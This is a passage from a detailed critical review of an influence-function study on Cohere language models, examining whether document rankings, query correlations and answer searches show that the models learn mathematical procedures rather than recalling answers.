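| "The boy hurt himself", not "The boy hurt herself" | 75% and 50% | 354 | 30% |

For facts, such as which country Warsaw is the capital of, no method exceeded 35 percent on this corpus or 26 percent on Wikipedia. This is still far better than chance, since the sentences the researchers removed for all the facts together made up about 1 percent of each corpus.

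The figure for facts is low partly because the test was difficult. Removing sentences did not reliably make the model lose facts. In the 5.6-billion-token corpus, 601 facts had enough supporting sentences to be worth testing. The filtered model lost 52 facts that the full model got right, but it also gained 30 that the full model got wrong. Sindlinger and colleagues attribute the gains to the removal of competing answers, so that the model can answer "Prague" once "Warsaw" is gone. Some of the 52 losses may be similar accidents, in which case there was no particular sentence for the method to find. The researchers also counted a sentence as a hit only if it mentioned both halves of the fact, although they had removed many sentences that mentioned just one.

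They also tried BM25, a simpler word-matching search formula similar to TF-IDF. It found sentences with reflexives such as "himself" perfectly, equalled the best influence method on the order of question words, and did worse on everything else. Influence functions therefore do more than match words, but word matching can work better for a pattern tied to a few specific words.

The comparison on facts is less fair to BM25. For each query, Sindlinger and colleagues ranked sentences by their score for the correct version minus their score for an incorrect one. With "Paris is in France" and "Paris is in Germany", the shared words cancel out, so BM25 searches for little more than "France". BM25 did much better when they ranked sentences by their score for the correct version alone.

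Subtracting the incorrect version helped the influence methods with reflexives and with words like "anymore", but made little difference for the other two patterns and the facts. Ruis and colleagues had no incorrect version to subtract, so their rankings show what makes a whole completion likely, including its phrasing and layout, and not specifically what makes "21" more likely than "22" as the answer to (7 - 4) * 7.

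Many of the other sentences in the top ten were related to the pattern. "The boy hurt his knee", for example, could help a model learn to write "The boy hurt himself". For facts, 66 percent of the sentences in K-FAC's top ten for the Wikipedia model contained only one half of the fact, and 19 percent contained both. Some of the sentences with one half could be useful, because a model trained on many sentences about Paris may become more likely to give it as an answer.

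Others look like errors. About 22 percent were fragments without a verb, such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." The researchers blame their practice of dividing by the size of the gradient, which gives a single name a lot of weight in a very short text. Ruis and colleagues made the same adjustment before reading their top documents, but their documents were 512 tokens long, so they should have had less trouble with fragments.

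Sindlinger and colleagues also tested the low-rank shortcut that made it possible to store the query gradients in the Cohere study. On 16 pairs of queries for each pattern, its rankings correlated at only 0.20 to 0.75 with those from two other scoring methods, which correlated with each other at 0.90 or above. This is much lower than the 0.96 that Ruis and colleagues measured against the full method on GPT-2. But the two alternatives also compress the gradients, so we can't tell from the disagreement which ranking is wrong. The test also ranked sentences by the difference between two similar scores, which magnifies small errors. Precision at 10 with the shortcut was at most 6 percentage points below that of the best alternative.

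### Removing influential text before pretraining

Finding sentences that contain a pattern is a useful test only if models learn the pattern from those sentences. In *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026) pretrained models with 67 million parameters on about 2.4 million sentences of English Wikipedia. For each of 15 grammatical phenomena, they used EK-FAC to rank the sentences by influence, set aside those that directly contained the phenomenon, and removed the top 60,000 of the rest, about 2.5 percent of the corpus. They then trained from scratch without the removed sentences, and repeated the experiment with five different sets of starting parameters.

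For comparison, the researchers removed random sentences of the same length and with similarly common words. Removing the influential sentences lowered accuracy more for every phenomenon and every starting point, by 3 to 44 percentage points, with a median of about 12. It also lowered accuracy more than removing the 60,000 sentences that BM25 ranked highest.

Removing a phenomenon's own influential sentences lowered accuracy on it by a median of 11.4 points, but removing another phenomenon's lowered it by only 0.3. So the influential sentences were not just good for learning English in general. The researchers also measured accuracy on questions they had not used to choose the sentences, whereas Ruis and colleagues used the same 50 questions for both. Accuracy fell on the new questions too, which suggests that the models had lost something more general than a few specific answers.

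The result is relevant to the Cohere study because the removed sentences did not contain the phenomenon itself. For instance, a model could learn from simpler sentences, such as "Several of ESPN's personalities also portray themselves," that patients investigate "themselves" and not "itself" even when a relative clause separates the noun from the pronoun. Similarly, a worked slope calculation might help a model with a slope problem whose numbers it has never seen. Dai and colleagues show that EK-FAC can find such indirectly useful text in pretraining data.

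Dai and colleagues also report that the drops were generally largest for phenomena the models had barely learned. The Cohere models could mostly solve the mathematical questions, and if their training data contained many redundant sources for a skill, removing even the most influential documents might have little effect. Dai and colleagues also trained for up to 40 passes over the corpus, which gave each sentence many chances to have an effect.

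A passage that appears only once in training may have much less lasting effect. In *Learned, Then Lost*, Speck and Shepard (2026) pretrained pairs of GPT-2 models that were identical until step 200 of 9,536, when one model in each pair received a 194-token passage that the other did not. Fifty steps later, the model that had seen the passage predicted it better than its counterpart did, by 0.039 nats for one passage and 0.044 for another. By the end of training, Speck and Shepard could no longer detect a difference for either passage.

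The first passage's effect must have faded, because the test would have detected it at its original size. The test could detect only effects of 0.079 nats or more, so it would have missed the second passage's effect even if it hadn't faded. Both passages also came very early in training, and the effects of later ones might have lasted longer. Still, the Cohere scores ignore when the model saw a document, and the experiment shows that this could matter because an early document may no longer make any difference.

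### From small models to the Cohere scores

These experiments are good evidence that the top-ranked documents in the Cohere study, as a group, influence the completions more than random documents do. They are much weaker evidence that any particular document's rank is accurate, so a slope worksheet ranked tenth may not have contributed more than one ranked four-hundredth.

Scale is a further uncertainty. The models that Sindlinger and colleagues and Dai and colleagues pretrained had at most 356 million parameters, about a twentieth the size of the smaller Cohere model and a hundredth the size of the larger. Ruis and colleagues report no removal test for the 35B model. Dai and colleagues cite evidence that training data affects small and large models in similar ways, which suggests that the scores may remain useful at larger scales. But they also cite the finding by Grosse and colleagues that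 the influential text for larger models shares fewer words with the query, so the kinds of documents that matter could change.

There is even less evidence that the sizes of the scores are accurate. A removal test can succeed if the method ranks useful documents near the top, whatever scores it gives them. Dai and colleagues state that their results do not show that the scores predict how large the effect of retraining will be. Yet the claim that individual documents influence mathematical completions less than factual ones depends on the sizes of the scores and on whether they are comparable across the two types of question.

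The tests on grammar and facts give a reason to doubt that the scores are equally accurate for facts and calculations. With the same method and model, precision at 10 ranged from 30 to 86 percent across grammatical patterns and was low for facts. These experiments did not measure it for step-by-step mathematics learned in pretraining. If EK-FAC finds the sources of calculations more or less easily than those of facts, the method could account for some of the contrast between the two in the Cohere study.

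This also limits what we can conclude when an answer is missing from the top documents. A method that often misses sentences stating a fact could also miss a document stating that 7 - 4 = 3. The factual queries are a check on this only if the method is about as good at finding documents that state sums as documents that state facts, and the removal tests did not measure that.

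## Comparing document influence across questions

If the models learned a procedure for slopes, the same documents should influence the answers to many slope questions, whereas factual questions should have few influential documents in common. To test this, Ruis and colleagues calculated the Pearson correlation between the two lists of 5 million influence scores for each pair of queries. Each model had 100 queries, which form 4,950 pairs. A high correlation means that the same documents tend to help or hurt both completions.

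### Correlations within each type of question

The average correlation between two slope questions was 0.32 for the 7B model, compared with 0.06 between two factual questions. For the 35B model, the average was 0.16 for linear equations and 0.03 for facts. Queries of different types, such as a slope question and an equation, mostly had little or no correlation. A control query that states the slope of a line and then asks for it had an average correlation of only 0.05 with the 7B slope questions, so the word "slope" and the instruction to think step by step can't explain the 0.32.

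A correlation of 0.32 means that a straight-line relationship between the two lists accounts for about 10 percent of the variation in either one (0.32 squared). The paper calls a document's influence on one query "strongly predictive" of its influence on another of the same type. That description fits the most similar pairs, whose correlations reach 0.96, but not the average pair of slope questions for the 7B model.

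The researchers also found the highest correlation between any question of one type and any query outside that type. They used this as a threshold and counted how many of the 190 pairs among the type's 20 questions exceeded it. For the 35B model's slope questions, the threshold was 0.30.

| Questions | Pairs above the threshold | Highest correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Slopes, 35B | 138 of 190 | 0.96 |
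| Slopes, 7B | 120 of 190 | 0.88 |
| Arithmetic, 7B | 84 of 190 | 0.96 |
| Linear equations, 35B | 34 of 190 | 0.95 |
| Facts, 7B | 5 of 780 | 0.63 |
| Facts, 35B | 0 of 780 | below the threshold |

This comparison is demanding because the threshold is the highest of many correlations. However, the paper is inconsistent about which queries set the threshold. It refers in one place to any query that does not involve reasoning, in another to any query that is not about slopes, and in a third to the control queries.

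Ruis and colleagues concede that the linear equations fail this test. They conclude that "more superficial things than procedural knowledge" can mainly explain those correlations, and connect this to the 35B model being weaker at the task. In their summary, they therefore claim the effect for three of the four combinations of model and task.

The counts for slopes and arithmetic look strong, but the 190 pairs are not separate pieces of evidence because they come from only 20 questions. If 16 of the 20 completions had the same layout, they would form 16 × 15 / 2 = 120 pairs, as many as the 7B slope questions have above the threshold. Nobody has shown that this happened, but the completions and all the correlations are public, so a reader could check by sorting the pairs by layout. The paper discusses only selected pairs.

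### Statistical significance

The paper reports p-values below 0.00000004 for the correlated pairs. A p-value is the probability of a correlation at least this far from zero if the two lists were unrelated. With 5 million documents, unrelated lists typically have a correlation within about 1/√5,000,000 = 0.00045 of zero. A correlation of 0.0025 is more than five times that, so it would produce a p-value this small, but it would account for less than a thousandth of a percent of the variation. Almost any consistent pattern in the scores will therefore pass this test.

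For most other pairs, the study reports a "strongly significant absence of correlation", with p-values around 0.004. But a small p-value is evidence that a correlation exists, not that it is absent. Here it corresponds to a correlation of about 0.0013, which is too small to matter. The case for a difference between facts and slopes therefore rests on the size of the correlations, 0.32 against 0.06, not their p-values.

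### What a correlation between two queries measures

The influence formula shows what makes two lists of scores agree. A document's score for a query is -*q*ᵀ*H*⁻¹*g*, where *q* is the query gradient, *H* the curvature and *g* the document gradient. If we write *a* for *H*⁻¹*q*, the score is -*a*ᵀ*g*. Two queries have different vectors, *a*₁ and *a*₂, but each document contributes the same *g* to both scores. Let *C* be the covariance table of the document gradients, which records how much their entries vary from document to document and how far they vary together. Then

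correlation = *a*₁ᵀ*Ca*₂ / √(*a*₁ᵀ*Ca*₁ × *a*₂ᵀ*Ca*₂)

The table *C* is the same for every pair of queries, so one pair can correlate more than another only if its two query gradients are more alike in the directions in which documents vary. This can happen even if no document contains a procedure.

Suppose a model has two parameters, and the document gradients vary equally and independently in both. If *a*₁ is (3, 1) and *a*₂ is (3, -1), the numerator is 3 × 3 - 1 × 1 = 8, the denominator is 10, and the correlation is 0.8. If the first parameter controls the layout of an answer and the second its numbers, the correlation is high because the layouts match, even though the entries for the numbers have opposite signs. The correlation would also be 0.8 if the first parameter instead controlled the use of the slope formula.

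The formula also limits how far the correlations can confirm that the scores are accurate. Both lists use the same document gradients and approximate curvature, so they share many of the same errors and can correlate strongly even if the scores are inaccurate.

Finding 1 still shows that the slope completions affect the 7B model's parameters in partly similar ways despite their different numbers. But the narrow recall hypothesis is about the numbers. Ruis and colleagues remark that the actual numbers hardly seem to affect the correlations, and suggest that the attention layers, which they mostly left out, may determine them. A model that recalled each step but always presented its work in the same way could also produce high correlations.

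### Procedure or layout

To separate the two explanations, we would want some questions that share only a procedure and others that share only a layout. A few of the paper's example pairs partly fit.

| Pair of queries | What the completions share | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Slopes through (94, 62) and (95, 19), and through (90, 20) and (94, 64) | The procedure and nearly every word except the numbers | 0.89 |
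| Two slope questions with the answer -22 | The procedure and most of the wording, but not the line breaks | 0.55 |
| Children on a bus, marbles in a jar (controls) | A sentence pattern | 0.38 |
| Symbol for gold, name for a housefly larva | A short sentence with the answer in quotation marks | 0.63 |
| A line with a given slope, bananas on a tree (controls) | Very little | 0.35 |
| Crab Nebula, fictional Goat Nebula (fact and control) | A sentence pattern and some vocabulary | -0.03 |

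The gold and housefly questions are the clearest evidence that layout matters. Their completions require unrelated facts and no calculation, yet their correlation of 0.63 is about twice the average for two slope questions in the same model. The children and marbles questions also reach a correlation of 0.38 without any procedure. The two nebula questions show that layout isn't always enough to produce a high correlation. It isn't always necessary for a correlation either, because the slope and banana controls have very different completions but still correlate at about 0.2 among positive scores and 0.44 among negative ones. The authors suggest that some documents may be generally unhelpful for such answers.

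The drop from 0.89 to 0.55 suggests that line breaks alone can matter a lot, but the two pairs may also come from different models. The paper attributes the 0.89 pair to the 35B model and the 0.55 pair to the 7B. The 7B label may be wrong, because elsewhere the paper prints a different 7B completion for one of the questions in that pair, laid out as a numbered list, and the version in the pair looks like the 35B model's answers. If both pairs come from the 35B model, the effect of the line breaks is easier to believe.

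The paired arithmetic questions share some of their numbers, so they don't show how well influence carries over to entirely new ones. The expressions (5 - 3) * 12 and (4 - 2) * 15 correlate at 0.94, but they have the same layout and both multiply by an intermediate result of 2. In their blog post, Ruis and colleagues describe a pair that correlates at 0.96, where both questions subtract 4 and then multiply by 7. They conclude that procedure and formatting both drive the correlations, which are highest when the two coincide. The examples support the part about formatting better, because no pair shares a procedure while differing completely in layout.

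Kim, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Form Over Content In Gradient-Based Data Attribution Methods*, varied question content and answer format independently. They rewrote the questions from five benchmarks, including school mathematics and general knowledge, in seven answer formats, such as true or false, four-option multiple choice, and JSON, a structured data format. They then measured how closely the directions of the answers' gradients matched, on a scale like that of a correlation, and corrected for noise. Different benchmarks in similar formats scored about 0.4, while the same benchmark in two dissimilar formats scored about 0, no higher than pairs with nothing in common. The pattern held for eight models with 1 to 13 billion parameters, and from early pretraining onwards.

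Kim and colleagues point out that influence studies such as the Cohere study concern pretraining documents, whereas they tested fine-tuning examples. That distinction holds for the document rankings, but a correlation between two queries compares the gradients of two question-and-answer pairs, so their result bears directly on Finding 1. It doesn't settle the matter, because they did not correct for curvature and their answers were mostly a letter or a word, with no working in which a procedure could appear. In a slope completion, a line such as "Slope = (change in y) / (change in x)" belongs to both the procedure and the layout.

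Sindlinger and colleagues used methods that correct for curvature to check whether the top-ranked sentences containing a grammatical pattern also contained the same word as the query. If the query used "anymore", for instance, they checked whether the sentences also used "anymore" rather than "ever". For words of this kind, about 30 percent of the sentences used a different word from the same category. For reflexives such as "himself" and for the order of question words, fewer than 3 percent did. Influence can therefore extend beyond the exact wording, but how far depends heavily on the pattern.

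### How much influence each document has

For their second finding, Ruis and colleagues ranked the documents with positive influence on each query and added up the scores of the top 5 percent, the top 20 percent and so on. At every point in the ranking, the total per nat was higher for most factual questions than for the mathematical ones. It also varied more among the factual questions than among the mathematical ones. The differences were larger for the 35B model, and the negative scores showed a similar pattern.

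The authors infer that the models depend less on each individual document when they reason. They attribute the variation to chance. A fact may appear in only a few documents, so a random sample of 5 million may or may not include highly influential ones, but demonstrations of subtraction are common enough that any large sample will contain plenty.

Both patterns could also result from comparing short answers with long ones. In an invented example, a factual answer carries 2 nats and a worked solution has 16 parts of 2 nats each. Suppose a typical document shifts the log-probability of any one part by 0.01, up or down, and shifts the factual answer by the same amount. Its influence on the factual answer is 0.01/2 = 0.005 per nat. If the signs of the 16 shifts in the worked solution are unrelated, some of them cancel, and the typical total is 0.01 × √16 = 0.04. Dividing by 32 nats gives 0.00125,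 a quarter of the score for the factual answer, even though the document affects each part as much as it affects that answer. Dividing by nats corrects for length only if the document shifts all the parts in the same direction, in which case the total is 0.16 and the score is again 0.005.

Cancellation would also make the totals steadier, because an average over many parts varies less than a single part. And the mathematical questions are far more alike than the factual ones, which range from chemistry to Shakespeare. Each mathematical set consists of 20 versions of one exercise, often with similar completions. We should expect the totals for the factual questions to vary more even if the models produced every answer in the same way.

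The control queries require no recall, yet they too had much higher and more variable influence per nat than the mathematical queries. The authors take this as a sign that low, steady influence is specific to reasoning and does not come from the wording of the questions. But it also shows that high influence per nat does not indicate recall. Many controls have short completions, like the factual queries, so length, or some other feature of the completions, is a serious rival explanation. A better comparison would use factual answers as long as the slope solutions, or score only the words and numbers that contain the answer.

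Low influence does not rule out recall either. Grosse and colleagues tested famous passages that their 52-billion-parameter model could complete from memory. For the opening of Tolstoy's *Anna Karenina*, the top document contained the exact sentence but had an influence of only 0.009. The top document for the Gettysburg Address had an influence of 0.452. These scores are not per nat, but the Gettysburg completion is only about five times as long, so length alone does not account for an influence about fifty times as large. The model had plainly memorised both texts, yet a single copy of the Tolstoy sentence appeared to matter very little.

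The comparison between the two Cohere models is also hard to interpret. For prompts that both models received, Ruis and colleagues divided the 35B model's top 50,000 scores by the 7B model's scores. The average ratio was 1.9 for facts and 1.3 for the slope questions. They suggest that the larger model learns more from the same documents, especially about facts. Part of the difference could come from dividing by nats, since a larger model that is more certain of its answer has a smaller divisor. But this can't explain all of it, because a smaller divisor would increase the size of positive and negative scores alike, and for facts the ratio among the most negative scores was only 0.85.

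### Why the steeper power laws are puzzling

If a model recalls a fact from a few documents, influence should also fall steeply down the ranking, with those documents far above the rest. The decline should be more gradual for a procedure learned from many demonstrations. Ruis and colleagues expected this pattern too, but found some evidence of the opposite.

When the researchers plotted score against rank for the top 500 documents, with both on logarithmic scales, the points fell roughly on a straight line. The scores therefore roughly follow a power law, meaning that score is proportional to rank raised to a fixed power, which is the slope of the line. With a slope of -0.36, the document at rank 100 has 100^-0.36, or 19 percent, of the top document's influence, and with a slope of -0.32, it has 23 percent.

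| Average slope | 7B, correct | 7B, incorrect | 35B, correct | 35B, incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematical queries | -0.36 | -0.33 | -0.36 | -0.38 |
| Factual queries | -0.34 | -0.34 | -0.32 | -0.34 |

The differences are small. Only the difference for the 35B model's correct answers is significant at the 5 percent level, and the effect disappears for the 7B model when the study includes incorrect answers. Where the effect appears, influence on the mathematical answers is lower overall but more concentrated in the top-ranked documents.

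Ruis and colleagues suggest that a model may have to see a fact many times before it memorises it, which would spread the influence on a factual answer over many documents that repeat the fact. They add that web pages and news, which make up much of the corpus, are more likely to contain useful facts than useful calculations. This explanation is plausible and agrees with the Tolstoy example. But if recall can produce either a flat or a steep ranking, the shape of the ranking can't be used to test for recall. The study's argument that reasoning draws on a more general set of documents therefore has to rest on the correlations and the lower scores per nat.

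A few extreme documents can dominate a Pearson correlation, so the slopes also help show whether the correlations are reliable. For three of the queries that Grosse and colleagues examined, the fitted power law had an infinite standard deviation, and a correlation calculated from such scores may not converge as the sample grows. The Cohere slopes imply lighter tails. If scores fall as rank to the power -0.36, the number of documents above a given score falls as that score to the power -1/0.36, or about -2.8. The standard deviation is finite whenever this exponent is below -2, so the correlations should converge, provided that the fit also holds for rarer documents. A correlation between ranks would be less sensitive to extremes, but Ruis and colleagues report only Pearson correlations.

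### Possible noise in the scores

The totals in the second finding include many small positive scores, which might be little more than noise. To illustrate how concentrated the influence is, Ruis and colleagues report that the top 5 percent of positively ranked documents contain 20 percent of the positive influence. If the scores were random and followed a bell curve centered on zero, that share would still be almost 15 percent. Grosse and colleagues warn that adding up only the positive scores can overstate influence that negative scores would cancel, and Ruis and colleagues repeat the warning.

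Comparing the two models gives more reason for concern. Both received the same 36 prompts, 16 factual and 20 about slopes. The 7B and 35B scores for the same prompt had an average correlation of just 0.02, or 0.03 for slopes alone. The highest was 0.19, for a prompt about the capital of Belgium, to which both models wrote exactly the same answer. Shared errors are less likely to inflate agreement between the two models than between two queries to one model, because each model has its own document gradients and curvature estimates.

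The authors think the 35B model relies on very different pretraining data, which would fit Grosse and colleagues' finding that influences are more abstract in larger models. That could explain some of the mismatch for slopes. It is less convincing for the question about the capital of Belgium, because Grosse and colleagues also found that for simple facts, the top 100 sequences often contained the necessary information regardless of model size.

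Other work makes such a complete mismatch surprising. Khaddaj, Engstrom and Mądry (2025), in *Small-to-Large Generalization*, trained language models of various sizes on ten different datasets and measured their loss on six test sets. The datasets that were good or bad for a model with 57 million parameters were generally also good or bad for one with 760 million, although the smaller model used 175 times less computation. The agreement was weaker on two question-answering tests. They also compared the influence of individual training examples in image classifiers. On the ImageNet dataset, influence scores from much smaller models predicted the largest model's behaviour almost as well as its own scores did, and the most helpful and most harmful images were largely the same across model sizes.

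Khaddaj and colleagues did not test individual documents in language models, where agreement may be much harder to find. The effect of a single page may depend on randomness in training, even though a whole dataset can have a large and consistent effect. Sindlinger and colleagues note that even the exact effect of removing one example is highly sensitive to the randomness of retraining. So the low correlation could reflect real differences between the models, errors in the method, or document effects too small to reproduce. In any of these cases, the ranking of most documents for one model is almost no help in predicting their ranking for the other.

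The top of the rankings seems more consistent. In their blog post, Ruis and colleagues report 18 documents with a slope procedure in the 7B model's top 100 lists and 8 in the 35B model's, with 6 documents appearing in both. The top 100 lists for 20 questions can include at most 2,000 of the 5 million documents, so six matches would be extremely unlikely if both rankings were random. These lists come from the rankings adjusted for gradient size, and the adjustment may have removed some noise.

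When the 35B model was asked for the slope of the line through (41, 23) and (18, 92), the most influential document was a page about the lunar eclipse of 8 December 1946 as seen from Rawaki, an atoll in Kiribati. No other query had an unrelated document in first place, but Ruis and colleagues noticed seemingly irrelevant documents elsewhere in the 35B rankings and none in the 7B rankings. The query that ranked the eclipse page first also had the steepest power law of all, with a slope of -0.45, so noise is a possible cause of the puzzling power-law slopes.

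One possible explanation is that the page has an unusually large gradient. Grosse and colleagues also found influential text that looked irrelevant, often in sequences where a few words accounted for nearly all the influence, and could not tell whether it reflected an error or a real effect. Large gradients are unlikely to explain the correlations among slope questions, because they should also have produced correlations between slopes and facts. Ruis and colleagues make a similar argument about the power laws, that noise should affect every type of query equally, but this holds only if the noise doesn't depend on the completion. The eclipse page is full of dates and times, and a long answer full of numbers might be more sensitive to it than a sentence about Mount Everest.

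## Reading the most influential documents for answers, procedures and code

The correlations could reflect either a shared procedure or a shared layout, so Ruis and colleagues also examined the most influential documents. They searched them for the answer to each question, described how they related to the mathematical questions, and counted how much of the influential text came from each part of the corpus.

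### The search for answers

The researchers used the rankings adjusted for gradient size. *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues, 2024) shows the value of this adjustment. Chang and colleagues tried to find the sentences that state a given fact. An older gradient method without the adjustment did fairly well when choosing from about 300 sentences per fact, but failed almost completely when searching 19.6 million. Chang and colleagues partly blamed the missing adjustment.

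The first search used keywords, which Ruis and colleagues wrote by hand for the factual questions and generated with a program for the mathematical ones. For the question about the world's smallest mammal, the bumblebee bat, the keywords range from "bumblebee bat" to "bee" and "small". For 5x + 21 = 91, they include "x = 14", "91 minus 21", "70 divided by 5 equals 14" and the bare numbers 5, 14, 21, 70 and 91. A single keyword was enough for a hit, which produced many false hits, so the researchers read every hit in the top 100 documents for each query.

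For the second search, the researchers used Command R+, a Cohere model with about 100 billion parameters, to search the top 500 documents for each query, whether or not they contained a keyword. On mathematical queries, it searched for one step at a time. For the step 4 + 2 = 6, they told it to accept 2 + 4 = 6, the same sum in words or in a story, and the sum inside a longer calculation, but to reject 6 - 2 = 4. They checked the matches by hand.

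Checking hits removes false ones but can't recover answers that Command R+ missed. The researchers confirmed that it found every answer they had found in their own search of the top 100 documents, and more, which is reassuring for that range. But they had no such comparison for ranks 101 to 500, and both searches could have missed the same things, such as a sum in a badly formatted table.

A factual answer counted as found only if one document contained all of it. The steps of a mathematical answer could appear in different documents, but every step had to appear. If one document stated 7 - 4 = 3 and another stated 3 * 7 = 21, the two together counted as containing the answer to (7 - 4) * 7.

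### How often the answers turned up

In the paper, Ruis and colleagues report finding answers in the top 500 documents for 55 percent of the factual queries for the 7B model and 30 percent for the 35B, compared with 7.4 percent and 0 percent of the mathematical queries. According to their blog post, these are shares of the queries that each model answered correctly, although a reader would naturally take them as shares of all 40 queries of each kind. They add that for each model they also found the answer to one factual question it got wrong.

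| Queries | Reported share | Among correct completions | Among all 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts, 7B | 55% | 11 of 20 | 12 |
| Facts, 35B | 30% | 6 of 20 | 7 |
| Mathematics, 7B | 7.4% | 2 of 27 | 2 |
| Mathematics, 35B | 0% | none | 0 |

We infer the total of 27 because two answers make up 7.4 percent only if there are 27 in all. If so, the 7B model got 13 of its 40 mathematical questions wrong, more than we would expect given that the researchers had chosen types of question on which it scored at least 80 percent. The contrast between facts and mathematics is large whichever total we use.

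Part of the contrast comes from the counting rule, because the search has to find every step of an answer. A two-step sum has two steps to find, and a slope has three, two subtractions and a division. Suppose the models recalled every step as they recall facts, and the search found each step as often as it found a fact. For the 7B model, the search would find both steps of a sum 0.55 × 0.55 = 30 percent of the time, and all three steps of a slope 17 percent of the time. With 27 correct completions split about evenly between the two, we would expect about six full answers, and the researchers found two. For the 35B model, the rates are 9 percent for equations, which take two steps, and under 3 percent for slopes. Even with all 40 completions correct, we would expect only about two full answers, and a search would find none about one time in eleven. The 35B model's zero is therefore weak evidence,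 but the 7B result is harder to explain by the counting rule.

The factual results also show how often this kind of search fails to find the answer when a model is recalling a fact. The 7B model must have recalled all 20 of the facts it got right, yet the search found no answer for nine of them, and it found none for 14 of the 35B model's. Ruis and colleagues think the search found answers less often for the larger model because its questions were more obscure, such as the year the Beinecke Library opened. They advise against comparing the two rates because the models' factual questions mostly differ.

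Such misses occur partly because the sample omits most of the corpus, but that is probably not the only reason. Chang and colleagues trained a model with 8 billion parameters on 160 billion tokens and scored the entire corpus for thousands of facts. Many of the most influential passages still did not state the fact. Some mentioned one of the names involved, and others contained the same kind of relation between different things. BM25, the word-matching formula, was better at finding passages that stated a fact, but their gradient method was better at finding passages that changed the model's prediction, which they measured by training the finished model for one more step on each passage. The mismatch between passages that stated a fact and passages that influenced the prediction shrank as models grew and trained on more text. It may therefore be smaller for the Command R models, but a missing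 answer clearly does not rule out recall.

Rankings for mathematical completions may have a further problem, because tokens the model is nearly certain of contribute little to the query gradient. A model gives each possible next token a raw score, then converts the scores to probabilities. If the token it writes has probability *p*, a small increase in that token's raw score raises its log-probability by 1 - *p* times the increase. This factor is 0.5 at a probability of 0.5, but only 0.01 at 0.99. Suppose the 7B model is almost certain that "3" follows "7 - 4 =" but could easily have opened with something other than "First, let's evaluate the expression". The opening will then contribute far more to the gradient than the "3" does. A document that taught the model 7 - 4 = 3 might rank low for this reason alone. Very familiar facts have the same problem, but the model was probably less certain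 of the obscure ones.

One comparison within the factual set suggests that the rankings respond to content. For each model, the search found the answer to only one of the 20 questions the model got wrong, compared with 11 and 6 of those the two models got right. This is expected if the method works, because a document that gives the correct answer should not make a wrong one more likely. But facts that are common in the corpus are also easier for a model to learn and more likely to be in the sample, which would produce the same difference.

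### Where the answers ranked

Answers might be missing from the top 500 mathematical documents because the sample of 5 million contained none. To check, Ruis and colleagues searched a subset of the sample using keywords and Command R+, then counted how many of the documents with answers had reached the top of the ranking. The appendix gives the cut-off as the top 0.02 percent, which would be 1,000 documents, but the blog post uses the same figure for the top 500, so the cut-off was probably 500.

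| Documents found | Total | At the top of the ranking | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, one step of a mathematical answer | 43 | 9 | 21% |
| 7B, full factual answer | 73 | 35 | 48% |
| 35B, one step of a mathematical answer | 7 | 4 | 57% |
| 35B, full factual answer | 17 | 15 | 88% |

For both models, documents with factual answers ranked among the most influential more often than documents with mathematical steps. The counts for the 35B model are so small that chance alone would produce a gap this wide about one time in eight.

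The shares are too high because the search was much more thorough at the top. The researchers used Command R+ to check all of the top 500 documents for each query, but they looked at only part of the rest, and only where a keyword matched. If they found one in ten of the answer documents lower down, the 34 documents with steps they found there for the 7B model would represent 340. The share in the top 500 would then be 9 of 349, or about 3 percent. For facts, it would be 35 of 415, or about 8 percent.

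The gap between steps and facts remains after this correction as long as the search was equally thorough for both. Ruis and colleagues expect that their keywords missed many more sums, in which case the true gap is wider. But the search missed facts too. The researchers found answers in Portuguese, French and Spanish only when a keyword happened to match, as when a French news article referred to Brussels as the bilingual capital. They found 8 such cases for the 7B model and 4 for the 35B, and believe they missed most of the others. If the search missed more facts than sums in the lower ranks, the gap is narrower than it appears.

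The paper concludes that even when an answer is in the sample, it usually isn't highly influential. That holds for the 7B model's individual steps, since 34 of the 43 documents containing them ranked outside the top 500. It does not hold for full answers, although there are only three, all for the 7B model. Two had their steps in the top 500. The third had its steps in documents ranked 896,542 and 4,997,351, the second near the bottom of the list.

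The check also provides little evidence about slopes and equations, because the documents contained hardly any answers to those questions. Among lower-ranked documents, the researchers found steps for 13 of the 20 arithmetic questions, but only three steps for all the slope and equation questions together. The direct evidence that answers were present but not influential comes almost entirely from one model doing arithmetic with numbers up to 20.

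Even a share of 3 percent is hundreds of times what chance would give, because the top 500 documents are only 0.01 percent of the sample. But the stated sums may not be why these documents rank high. Arithmetic worksheets would probably rank high for arithmetic questions anyway, and a page with enough small sums is likely to include 5 - 3 = 2.

One worksheet gives solutions to exercises on the order of operations, including the step from 2(5 - 3) to 2(2). It ranks second for (5 - 3) * 12 and therefore counts as containing part of the answer. But it is also in the top 10 for 11 of the 20 arithmetic questions, so Ruis and colleagues conclude that it is influential mainly for reasons other than this partial answer. By contrast, a page on the common housefly, which mentions that the larvae are called maggots, ranks sixth for the 35B model's question about the larva's name and is not in the top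 10 for any other query. The top document for the Everest question, a list of trivia questions with their answers, is in the top 10 for four factual queries, including one about the largest ocean, which it also answers.

The worksheet suggests a better test that needs no new scores. It would take every document that states 7 - 4 = 3 and compare its rank for (7 - 4) * 7 with its rank for arithmetic questions that don't involve this sum. The document's layout and subject are the same in both cases. If stored sums matter, these documents should rank higher for the question that uses the sum. Ruis and colleagues report such comparisons only for individual examples.

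### Documents that demonstrate a procedure

The methods in the top documents might explain their influence if the answers don't. Ruis and colleagues looked for documents that show how to calculate the slope between two points. They found 20, 7 with the calculation in code and 13 with it as an equation. One is a JavaScript function that takes the coordinates of two points, handles vertical lines separately, and divides the difference in *y* by the difference in *x*. Another is a multiple-choice question whose correct option is the slope formula.

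At least one of these documents that demonstrate the procedure is in the 7B model's top 100 for 16 of the 20 slope questions, and in the 35B model's top 100 for all 20. They fill 38 of the 2,000 places in the 7B lists and 51 of the 2,000 in the 35B lists, or about 2 to 3 percent. Only 8 documents account for all 51 places in the 35B lists, so each appears for about six questions on average. We would expect this repetition from text that teaches a method, but a document that merely resembles the layout of the completions would recur in the same way.

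Whether 38 or 51 places is a lot depends on how many documents with slope procedures the sample of 5 million contains. If it contains 20, nearly all of them were highly influential, which would be a remarkable result. If it contains 2,000, or one document in 2,500, then 99 percent of them never reached a top 100. Ruis and colleagues looked for answers at lower ranks but do not report a similar count for procedures. They discount the answers partly because most of the documents that state a step rank low, but we don't know whether most documents that explain slopes rank low too.

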